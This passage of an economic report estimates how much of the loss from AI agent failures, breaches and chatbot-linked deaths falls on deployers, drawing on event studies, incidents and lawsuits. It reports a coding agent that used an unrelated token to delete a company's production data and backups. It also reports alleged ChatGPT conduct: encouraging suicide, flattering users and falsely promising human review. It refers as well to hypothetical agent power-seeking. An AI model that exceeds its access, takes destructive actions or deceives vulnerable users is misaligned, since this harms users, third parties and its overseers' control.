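Fourteen cases are too few to be conclusive, but research on pollution supports the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fell by about as much as their legal penalties would explain. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager. Share values fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. In one estimate, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

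That sample predates social media, which might have made customers less forgiving. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

Fraud, by contrast, costs companies far more in lost stock value than in legal penalties. In a 1993 study by Karpoff and Lott, described by the University of Washington, fraud reduced the value of a company's stock by $60.8 million on average, and fines and other legal costs made up only 5.5% of that loss. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* covers companies that had misled investors about their accounts. Part of the fall in stock value in such cases corrects a price that was too high. Even excluding that part, the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

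### Stolen customer data

Data breaches are closer to what an AI agent might do. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) finds that when attackers took personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the firm's out-of-pocket costs. The excess was larger where the attack slowed sales growth more, as one would expect if customers were leaving. By contrast, the paper's starting model predicts no harm to the reputation of a firm with enough money, because customers and investors already know the firm's risks and learn nothing from a successful attack.

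An earlier version, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), found that sales growth fell at large firms and at retailers. Firms also cut their chief executives' bonuses after an attack. A manager who expects to lose a bonus has a personal reason to choose a careful agent, even if the firm's shareholders bear most of the cost.

The evidence on breaches is less settled than the evidence on pollution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* finds no significant abnormal returns across the market for incidents from 2012 to 2022. It corrects for larger swings in share prices around bad news and for the tendency of different companies' returns to move together, both of which can make a result look more certain than it is. The two findings can both be true if investors punish the theft of customers' financial data but react little to most other incidents.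 Investors' response to a breach is therefore too uncertain for a deployer to assume it will be mild or for a regulator to rely on it as punishment.

### What a share price leaves out

An event study measures what shareholders lost, but a rival may have gained much of it. That gain can also distort the measurement. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about Intel raising the share price of AMD, a competing chipmaker. Suppose a deployer's shares fall 2% and its rivals' gains push the industry index up 1%. A study benchmarked against that index will report a 3% loss. If the news instead frightens investors about the whole industry, the index falls and the study understates the loss.

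Stock prices also move only when investors are surprised. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others that found stock prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. The company may still lose just as many customers, and its shares may fall less only because investors had marked them down in advance.

The fine and the reputational loss are not always independent. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that legal penalties influence what people infer from misconduct. A firm that broke a rule despite the threat of a huge fine may look more reckless than one that risked a small fine, so raising the fine can also change the reputational penalty.

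The British percentages are also of little use for estimating the effect of disasters. For a company worth $500 million, a reputational loss of 2.31% is about $11.6 million. That would exceed a $10 million loss, but it is only 2.3% of a $500 million one. Armour and colleagues found no link between the reputational loss and how much a company had to pay. An enormous leak might well drive away all of a company's clients, but even then its owners could not lose more than the company was worth.

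### Evidence from AI incidents

There is little research on AI failures. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. But a fall in value can include expected fines and repair bills, so the result doesn't show how much came from lost trust.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21%, more than ten times the fall in the British cases. It covers only five firms, so one unlucky week at one of them could account for much of the average.

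*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares more exposed to news about AI risks earn different returns. It found a consistent effect only for misinformation. The study examined news coverage rather than failures, but it found no sign that investors routinely penalize companies for the other risks.

Alfi and Cone (2026) write in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows the true financial impact of AI incidents because nobody tracks them consistently.

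*RealHarm* (2025) collected publicly reported failures of language-model applications and found damage to the deployer's reputation in almost 90% of them and legal liability in over 10%. Reputational damage was bound to be common, because the collection excludes failures that nobody reported. The consequences were severe in about a fifth of the cases with reputational damage, and the deployer often took the system offline, as the parcel company DPD did with its chatbot. A deployer that does this loses the everyday profit it chose the agent for.

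Allmendinger and colleagues compare two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 that fit the distinction between customers and strangers. The company's Gemini chatbot told one of its users, a student, to die. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic by 60–80% to independent Turkish news outlets, which had no subscription to cancel. Alphabet's investor filings covered the first type of risk both before and after the incident, but never covered the second.

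When an AI agent harms strangers, however, the deployer's customers may see a risk to themselves. A paper mill that poisons a river still makes good paper, so its customers learn nothing about their own purchases. But if the freight company's agent uses a stolen password to enter a stranger's computers, every client that has given the agent access to its own systems has reason to worry. The penalty for harming strangers could then be well above zero, depending on whether clients saw the failure as a sign of how the agent might treat them. Few such cases have yet been available for event studies.

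### Private firms, few suppliers and shared models

Event studies measure changes in share prices, so they leave out private companies. The owners of a private company still lose the profit from customers who leave, but they may not learn how much until contracts come up for renewal or the company next needs money. For a start-up with three large clients, losing one could cost a third of its revenue, which is proportionally far more than the losses in the British sample.

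Shavell shows that market power does not change how much care a fully liable firm takes, because damages are a cost and any firm makes more profit when its costs are lower. But a damaged reputation costs the firm money only if customers buy less or pay less, and customers have few alternatives when a few firms supply everyone.

Market power also raises the profit a deployer loses when a customer leaves. Suppose a competitive deployer earns $50,000 a year from a client and a dominant one earns $400,000. After a failure, the dominant deployer can expect to lose more profit per client unless its clients are less than an eighth as likely to leave as the competitive deployer's. A hospital with only one possible supplier will probably stay, though it could go back to processing bills by hand.

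Even where there are many deployers, most may use the same few models. The hospital could cancel its contract and find that the new billing company's agent runs on the same model that leaked its records. The old company would lose the business, but the hospital would be no safer, and a hospital that knew this would have less reason to switch.

Sometimes users cannot tell whose model failed. If a phone company's agent carries the company's name, customers will blame the company, and the developer may escape notice. That raises the deployer's share of the loss and weakens the developer's reason to fix the model. If customers instead conclude that AI agents in general are unsafe, the loss spreads across the industry. With 20 deployers of equal size, the one whose agent failed would bear only a twentieth of it.

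### Customers and strangers in the three failures

| Failure | Victims who trade with the deployer | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Security breach at the payroll company | Client businesses | The clients' employees |
| Mishandled crisis at the phone company | The customer in danger | The customer's family |
| Power-seeking by the freight company's agent | The business partner whose account paid for the servers | Owners of other systems the agent enters |

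The payroll company faces the clearest reputational penalty, because its clients lose money, can see which supplier failed them and can usually find another. The employees whose bank details leaked cannot leave the payroll company themselves, but they can complain to their employers, who are its clients. The employees' losses therefore lose the company business only as far as its clients care about them.

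A phone company whose billing agent mishandles a customer's suicidal crisis may lose few other customers, even though the main victim is a customer, as in the cases that bring large penalties. Most people with an unpaid phone bill do not expect to be suicidal when they discuss it, so they may see little risk to themselves. A firm that sells a counselling agent has much more to lose, because its users are paying for help in such a crisis.

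Power-seeking mostly harms people who do no business with the deployer. The freight company's business partner can demand better terms or stop working with it, as a cheated customer would. When the harm falls on anyone else, the evidence from pollution suggests that the company's reputational penalty is near zero, unless its own clients decide that they could be next.

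## Security breaches: how the loss is divided

When an AI agent deletes data, leaks it or lets an attacker in, the deployer's share of the loss depends mainly on whose work relied on the data. A deployer that loses its own records bears much of the loss because it can't do business until it recovers them. If its product instead fails inside a client's systems, it may lose little more than some fees. If the failure also harms the client's customers, the total loss grows, but the deployer loses no revenue from them because they don't pay it.

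A single failure can fit all three descriptions, depending on which firm counts as the deployer. One example is the April 2026 failure at PocketOS, the small software company whose coding agent deleted its data and backups in nine seconds.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its programmers used Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the failure to Friday 24 April.

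In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how an agent deleted the storage volume that held the live data of the whole business. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting the volume, which was hosted by a company called Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the command.

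PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know it could also delete data. The ordinary backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday Crane announced that he had been in touch with the chief executive and had the data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30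 minutes of that contact. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site.

PocketOS was a deployer because it put the agent to work, and the failure hit its own systems. But Cursor's maker was also a deployer, since PocketOS was its user and the rental companies were PocketOS's customers.

The public accounts describe the losses in hours of work and give no sums of money. Crane worked for two days straight and contacted lawyers. PocketOS's payment service was still charging new customers who no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected that to take weeks to sort out, but wrote this before Railway recovered the data. The rental companies did emergency work by hand, and some of their customers presumably waited for cars.

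Railway spent staff time on the recovery and then changed its systems. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company says customers can now undo any deletion for 48 hours, including one an agent orders directly. Cursor's maker and Anthropic seem to have paid nothing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

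PocketOS's share of the extra work depends on how many customers it has. As a rough estimate, suppose Crane put in 40 extra hours and each rental company put in eight. With five rental companies, PocketOS would have done half of the extra work. With 20 it would have done a fifth, and with 100 about 5%. Its share of the cost would be higher if it gave customers credits or lost customers.

Railway's rescue kept the loss small, but PocketOS could not have counted on it. Eleven days earlier, in a support thread called *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that the same command deleted data permanently. It is unclear whether the disaster backups could have saved that customer's data. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer who had wiped a database with a different command asked for the help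 PocketOS had received. An employee replied that the two cases were very different. Publicity may have helped PocketOS, since Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within a week.

The AI companies don't seem to have lost much business from PocketOS over the failure. Crane told ABC News that he would still use AI every day. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that he blamed Railway's setup more than the agent, and accepted that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a key to its live systems on a computer the agent could search. Similar deletions have continued. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

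### Jaguar Land Rover, a firm whose own operations stopped

Nobody has measured the PocketOS losses properly, so the best evidence on failures that hit a firm's own systems comes from ordinary cyberattacks. One such attack, in which AI agents played no known part, hit the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in late August 2025. Hackers broke into its computers, and JLR then stopped production for about five weeks.

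The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyber attacks, put the UK economy's loss from the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) hack at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6–2.1 billion. More than half fell on JLR, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. The rest fell on about 5,000 other organisations, mostly suppliers and dealers, and on local businesses such as hotels and restaurants.

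According to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*, the model assumes that JLR lost about £108 million a week in profit and fixed costs over the five weeks, or £540 million, and needed another £50–150 million to rebuild its systems. Together these are only about a third of the £1.9 billion total, so the rest of JLR's share presumably comes from the slow restart, which the centre expected to last until January 2026.

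The centre made its estimate in October 2025, before JLR had published any results. The later accounts don't settle the matter. JLR (2025) reported a loss of £485 million for July to September, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, but US tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models also contributed. WardsAuto gives the direct cost of the attack in that quarter as £196 million. Autocar Professional reports about £150 million, including suppliers' claims for the halted production, which moved some of the suppliers' losses back to JLR.

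JLR was still negotiating a cyber insurance policy when the attack came, so it had no insurer to share its costs. The shutdown also threatened to bankrupt some of its suppliers, and JLR began paying some in advance to keep them going, as Martin reports in *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group*.

In September 2025 the British government ordered its export credit agency to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion to JLR, although the deal fell outside the agency's normal criteria, according to Autocar Professional's *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*. In Parallel Parliament's *Jaguar Land Rover* (2026), a minister explains that JLR supports 154,000 British jobs. JLR (2026) reports that it had borrowed none of the money by 31 March 2026, so the Cyber Monitoring Centre's assumption that taxpayers would pay nothing was still correct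 on that date.

A guarantee still puts taxpayers at risk. If JLR had borrowed the full amount and there was a 2% chance of losing all of it, the expected cost to taxpayers would have been £30 million, less than 2% of the total loss. The larger cost may come later if other large firms expect a rescue, as the centre warned, and take less care.

JLR's share of the loss may be higher than the centre's division implies. Some buyers who couldn't get a Range Rover bought another make or waited a few months, so part of JLR's lost profit went to someone else or was only delayed.

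### CrowdStrike, a product that failed inside other firms

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers. This was not an AI failure, but it resembles what could happen if one agent product failed at thousands of clients on the same day.

The outage cost Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, an estimated $5.4 billion, Gizmodo reports. Parametrix, the insurance analytics firm behind that estimate, expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that loss. The estimate excludes losses to smaller businesses and stranded travellers.

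CrowdStrike compensated clients mainly with free products and longer subscriptions. In August 2024 it told investors that it expected these to reduce its revenue by about $60 million over the following half-year, about 1.1% of $5.4 billion. The company also had legal bills and repair costs, but few clients left. Its gross retention rate, the share of subscription revenue it keeps from existing clients, stayed at about 97%.

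Delta Air Lines, the worst-hit airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights. It put the damage at $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, though it saved $50 million on fuel. Fortune (2024) reports that Delta's chief executive said CrowdStrike had offered nothing but free consulting advice. CrowdStrike said its own chief executive had offered help and received no answer. Its lawyers argued that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

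Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 for gross negligence, which can defeat a liability cap. One cybersecurity lawyer told Security Management that the negligence claim was unlikely to succeed, and that most security vendors' contracts would leave a client with only a nominal victory. But in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence. ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* quotes the judge referring to Delta's claim that a test on one computer would have revealed the error.

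News outlets disagreed about which side the ruling favored. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its case. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed the claims the judge had dismissed and those Delta had already withdrawn, including product liability. Even if Delta recovered $500 million, CrowdStrike's total payments would be about 10% of the $5.4 billion.

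Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, the Delta supplier where the failure began. The US Department of Transportation classed the resulting cancellations as within the airline's control, according to *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, and passengers who wanted refunds sued Delta.

### Drift, an AI product with access to hundreds of firms

Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many businesses connect it to their customer records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen access tokens to get into the systems that businesses had connected to Drift. They were active for at least ten days, according to TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued*.

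Security Boulevard reports that the attackers entered through Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and spent several months inside Salesloft's and Drift's systems. The campaign may have reached more than 700 organisations. The chat agent made no bad decision, so the breach is not evidence of how agents behave in rare situations. But an agent needs credentials to work in a client's systems, and a thief who steals those credentials from one supplier can enter the systems of all its clients.

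The harm then spread along chains of contracts. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that the attack had reached several vendors those firms use. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) describes a lawsuit on behalf of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with property companies. Those companies were customers of the software firm AppFolio, which was a client of Salesloft.

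Each client had to pay for its own clean-up. Google advised organisations to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift and to check the connected systems for signs of a break-in. Salesloft hired outside investigators and faced lawsuits. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft's Drift Data Breach* called the breach a business crisis that threatened Salesloft's reputation and its merger with a rival, Clari, announced two weeks earlier. The two companies merged anyway, and in May 2026 Salesloft still listed Drift among their services.

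Salesloft's share of the loss can only be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose 700 clients spent $50,000 each, or $35 million in total, and Salesloft spent $5 million. Suppose also that each of the 72,000 people lost two hours, valued at $20 an hour, which adds $2.9 million. Salesloft would then have borne about 12% of the loss before any lawsuit.

A settlement would probably not change this division much. Orrick's *Parties reach $1.995M settlement in mortgage company data breach action* (2026) covers an ordinary breach that may have exposed the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 285,000 people. The settlement, proposed more than three years after the breach, comes to $7 a person before lawyers' fees. At that rate, Salesloft and AppFolio would together owe the 72,000 people about $500,000. If Salesloft paid all of it, its share of the loss would rise to about 13%.

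Breaches also tend to cost the breached firm less than readers of the news might expect. In a 2016 study of about 12,000 cyber incidents, Sasha Romanosky found that a typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue. The study counts only the firm's costs, which isn't enough to calculate the firm's share of the total loss. If a breach cost the firm $200,000 and exposed 20,000 people who each lost $40 worth of time, the firm would bear 20% of the $1 million total.

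### Estimates of the deployer's share

The estimates below are rough and were made for this report. They are based on the incidents above and on assumed figures, because no published study measures these shares for AI agents. They leave out insurance and legal fees, and they assume that the deployer can pay what it owes and recovers nothing from the developer.

In the first case, a failure in the deployer's own systems causes a total loss of $1 million. The central estimate is that the deployer bears 60% of the loss before compensation, in line with JLR's "more than half". The low estimate is 20%, as in the count of hours for PocketOS with 20 customers. The high estimate is 90%, which fits a firm whose lost data mattered to almost nobody else. Suppliers count as users here because they too can seek redress under a contract.

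In the second case, the agent damages the systems of a user that pays the deployer $100,000 a year, half of which is profit. The total loss is again $1 million. In the low estimate, which is based on CrowdStrike's experience, the user receives a small credit and stays. In the central estimate, the user has a 30% chance of recovering a year's fees and a 20% chance of leaving, which would cost the deployer three years of profit. In the high estimate, the chance of leaving rises to 50%, the user always recovers at least a year's fees, and there is a 10% chance that a court sets aside the liability cap and awards the user its whole loss.

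The third case adds $1.9 million of harm to the user's customers and $100,000 of public spending, for a total of $3 million. In the low estimate, the customers recover nothing. In the central estimate, they have a 50% chance of recovering a fifth of their loss (close to $7 for a person who lost $40), and the deployer and the user split the payment. In the high estimate, they always recover two-fifths, split the same way, and a regulator fines the deployer $100,000.

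| Deployer's expected costs, $ thousand (low / central / high) | Own systems | A user's systems | User's customers too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its own losses | 200 / 600 / 900 | 5 / 20 / 50 | 5 / 20 / 50 |
| Payments to users | 20 / 30 / 20 | 5 / 30 / 185 | 5 / 30 / 185 |
| Payments to third parties | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 95 / 380 |
| Fines | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Profit lost with departing customers | 30 / 50 / 80 | 0 / 30 / 75 | 0 / 30 / 75 |
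| Total | 250 / 680 / 1,000 | 10 / 80 / 310 | 10 / 175 / 790 |

The deployer's share is each total divided by the social loss. The four middle columns of the next table show who bears the loss after compensation in the central estimate. Like the payroll company's table, they leave out profit that moves to rivals.

| What the failure hits | Deployer | Users | Third parties | Society | Deployer's share (low / central / high) |
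|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The deployer's own systems | 63% | 22% | 12% | 3% | 0.25 / 0.68 / 1.00 |
| A user's systems | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0.01 / 0.08 / 0.31 |
| The user's customers too | 5% | 35% | 57% | 3% | 0.003 / 0.06 / 0.26 |

In the earlier worked example, the payroll company's share was 0.47, between the low and central estimates for a failure in the deployer's own systems. That makes sense, because the company held the data itself but much of it belonged to other people. The billing company's agent also leaks other people's data from the company's own systems. If most of the harm falls on hospitals and patients, the billing company's share will be near the low estimate, or below it for a very large leak.

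The result for a user's systems depends most on how large the loss is compared with the fee. For the same user, the central estimate would be about 0.74 if the total loss were $100,000 and 0.008 if it were $10 million. The deployer's costs hardly change between a $1 million failure and a $10 million one, because the fee limits both the capped damages and the profit lost when a user leaves.

### Why more clients can mean a smaller share

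A company that wipes its own records loses sales and staff time in proportion to how badly it needed those records. A software supplier's costs are not tied to its client's business in this way. For example, Delta needed its computers to run an airline, but CrowdStrike earned only a software fee from Delta.

A supplier's repair cost per client also falls as the number of clients grows. Suppose a supplier spends $2 million finding and correcting a fault that costs each client $1 million. The supplier's repair bill is 17% of the total loss with ten clients, but 0.2% with 1,000. CrowdStrike could write one corrected update for everyone, but its clients' technicians had to restart many of the crashed computers by hand.

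A supplier with 1,000 clients paying $100,000 each has revenue of $100 million a year. If its agent fails at all of them and each client loses $1 million, the total loss is $1 billion. Under the central estimate, the supplier would bear $80 million of this, which it might survive. Under the high estimate, it would bear $310 million, which could be more than the whole company is worth. Its actual share could then be lower than 0.31 because it might be unable to pay everything it owed, even if the clients won their lawsuits.

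On the other hand, a failure at 1,000 clients is much harder to hide than a failure at one. Clients can compare notes and share the cost of a lawsuit, and a court may be less forgiving of a supplier that sent the same untested change to everyone. If the clients also left at the same time, the supplier would lose far more than the central estimate assumes. CrowdStrike's clients mostly stayed, but a supplier whose agent is easier to replace than security software might lose more of them.

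If suppliers paid for every loss, users would have less reason to limit the damage, which they can often do. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of offers of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup somewhere else. But a supplier's share of 0.08 could rise a great deal, making suppliers more careful, before careless users became the main worry.

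## Mishandled crises: how the loss is divided

If someone in acute danger dies after an AI agent responds badly, most of the loss falls on the person who died, who cannot be compensated. A court can only order the deployer to pay the family. Such payments are usually far below the value US agencies place on a life, and most families would struggle to win one. In the central estimates below, the deployer bears about 1% or 2% of the loss, compared with 6% or more for a security breach.

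People who never used the agent can also die if it encourages a user who is planning violence or losing touch with reality. Most of the lawsuits so far are against OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT.

### Rare in each conversation, common in total

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Only one message in 2,000 contains any sign of suicidal thoughts, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society points out. The paper also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups.

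These figures date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. Multiplying them by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be in crisis for many weeks.

How often ChatGPT responds badly is harder to establish, partly because even the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to its automated graders, the model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. If it were 1%, 12,000 people a week would get a bad response while showing signs of suicidal planning. Most of them would probably not be harmed by it.

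A phone company's support agent talks to far fewer people in crisis. If one billing chat in 100,000 involves someone at risk and the agent handles five million chats a year, f is 50. That is still far more than the billing company's one email a century, so the phone company could learn a lot from its own records about how its agent responds. It would seldom learn, though, what happened to the customer after the chat.

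### Lawsuits over users who died

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths described here, so the claims below are allegations unless a company has admitted them.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim that ChatGPT helped him plan his death over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm without ending the conversation. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

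Joshua Enneking, a ChatGPT user, died in August 2025. According to *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, an account by his mother's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT had told him that describing an imminent plan would bring in human reviewers and the police. The lawyers say that he described one for hours on the day he died, and that nobody came because no such review existed. His mother, Karen, is suing for wrongful death, negligence and a defective product, and wants damages and changes to ChatGPT.

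Her case is now one of 33 against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge is coordinating, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that in July plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules on defective products.

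Megan Garcia brought one of the earliest cases, suing Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, a Character.AI user, had died by suicide, and she says the chatbot never directed him to a helpline. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with her on undisclosed terms, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the loss they bore. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a late-2026 round-up of the suits against OpenAI, mentions no payment in any of them.

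### Lawsuits over people who never used the agent

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court, claiming that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and directed them at her. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court. The alleged failure harmed both a user, Soelberg, and a third party, his mother.

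OpenAI asked the federal judge to throw out the son's case, arguing that the family was seeking damages twice for the same events. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge refused in April 2026 because whether the model encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

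The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is also suing OpenAI over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The largest group of cases concerns Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, and she opened another. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports 41 suits by families, survivors, the province and the school district, all before one federal judge in California.

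The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI denies that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had any part in the decision, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to report the account, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The company says it did not report the account because the account did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026).

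One argument for a high threshold is that it limits false warnings. Suppose that among 800 million users, one in a million, or 800 people, is planning an attack. A filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would produce 720 correct warnings and about 80,000 false ones. But this argument is much weaker if OpenAI's staff had already read this account and judged the threat credible, as the plaintiffs claim.

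OpenAI also argues in court that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that OpenAI argues it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's violent threats. Infobae reports that the company points out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

### The same death in two countries

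OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases moved to British Columbia, and the judge will hear that request on 17 December. The company argues that local courts are best placed to judge the questions the shooting raises about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

The move would also reduce what OpenAI might have to pay. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say that Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that the families of children who die through someone's wrongdoing usually recover nothing under British Columbia's compensation law. OpenAI's share of the loss from a child's death could therefore be close to zero in a British Columbia court but substantial in a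 California one.

*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province's own suit seeks the cost of a new school. Governments rarely sue to recover society's share of a loss, and the province may fail for the same reasons that cities generally cannot bill a negligent firm for an ambulance.

### The states' cases

Eight US states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it advertised ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when the chatbot had encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

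These suits rely largely on consumer-protection law. A state that proves the advertising was misleading may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. The states could therefore make OpenAI pay for failures even where no family can win damages.

### Whether the chatbot caused the death

In its defence in the Raine case, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blames his misuse of the product.

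Plaintiffs reply that OpenAI's design choices undid the value of those referrals. A hundred referrals do little to clear the company if the rest of the conversation worked against them. The Raines describe a model built to agree with users and seem human. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times.

Prior illness is not a complete defence either, because negligence law generally holds a careless party responsible for the harm it causes even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Some plaintiffs deny any prior illness. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental health problems, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

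Other evidence is mixed. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a man with earlier bouts of depression who blames ChatGPT for his stay in a psychiatric hospital. He acknowledges in his complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

The companies' best argument is that when 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, some will die whatever the chatbot does. A court sees only the deaths, not the people who had similar conversations and lived. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's independent act, which can break the legal link between somebody else's mistake and the death.

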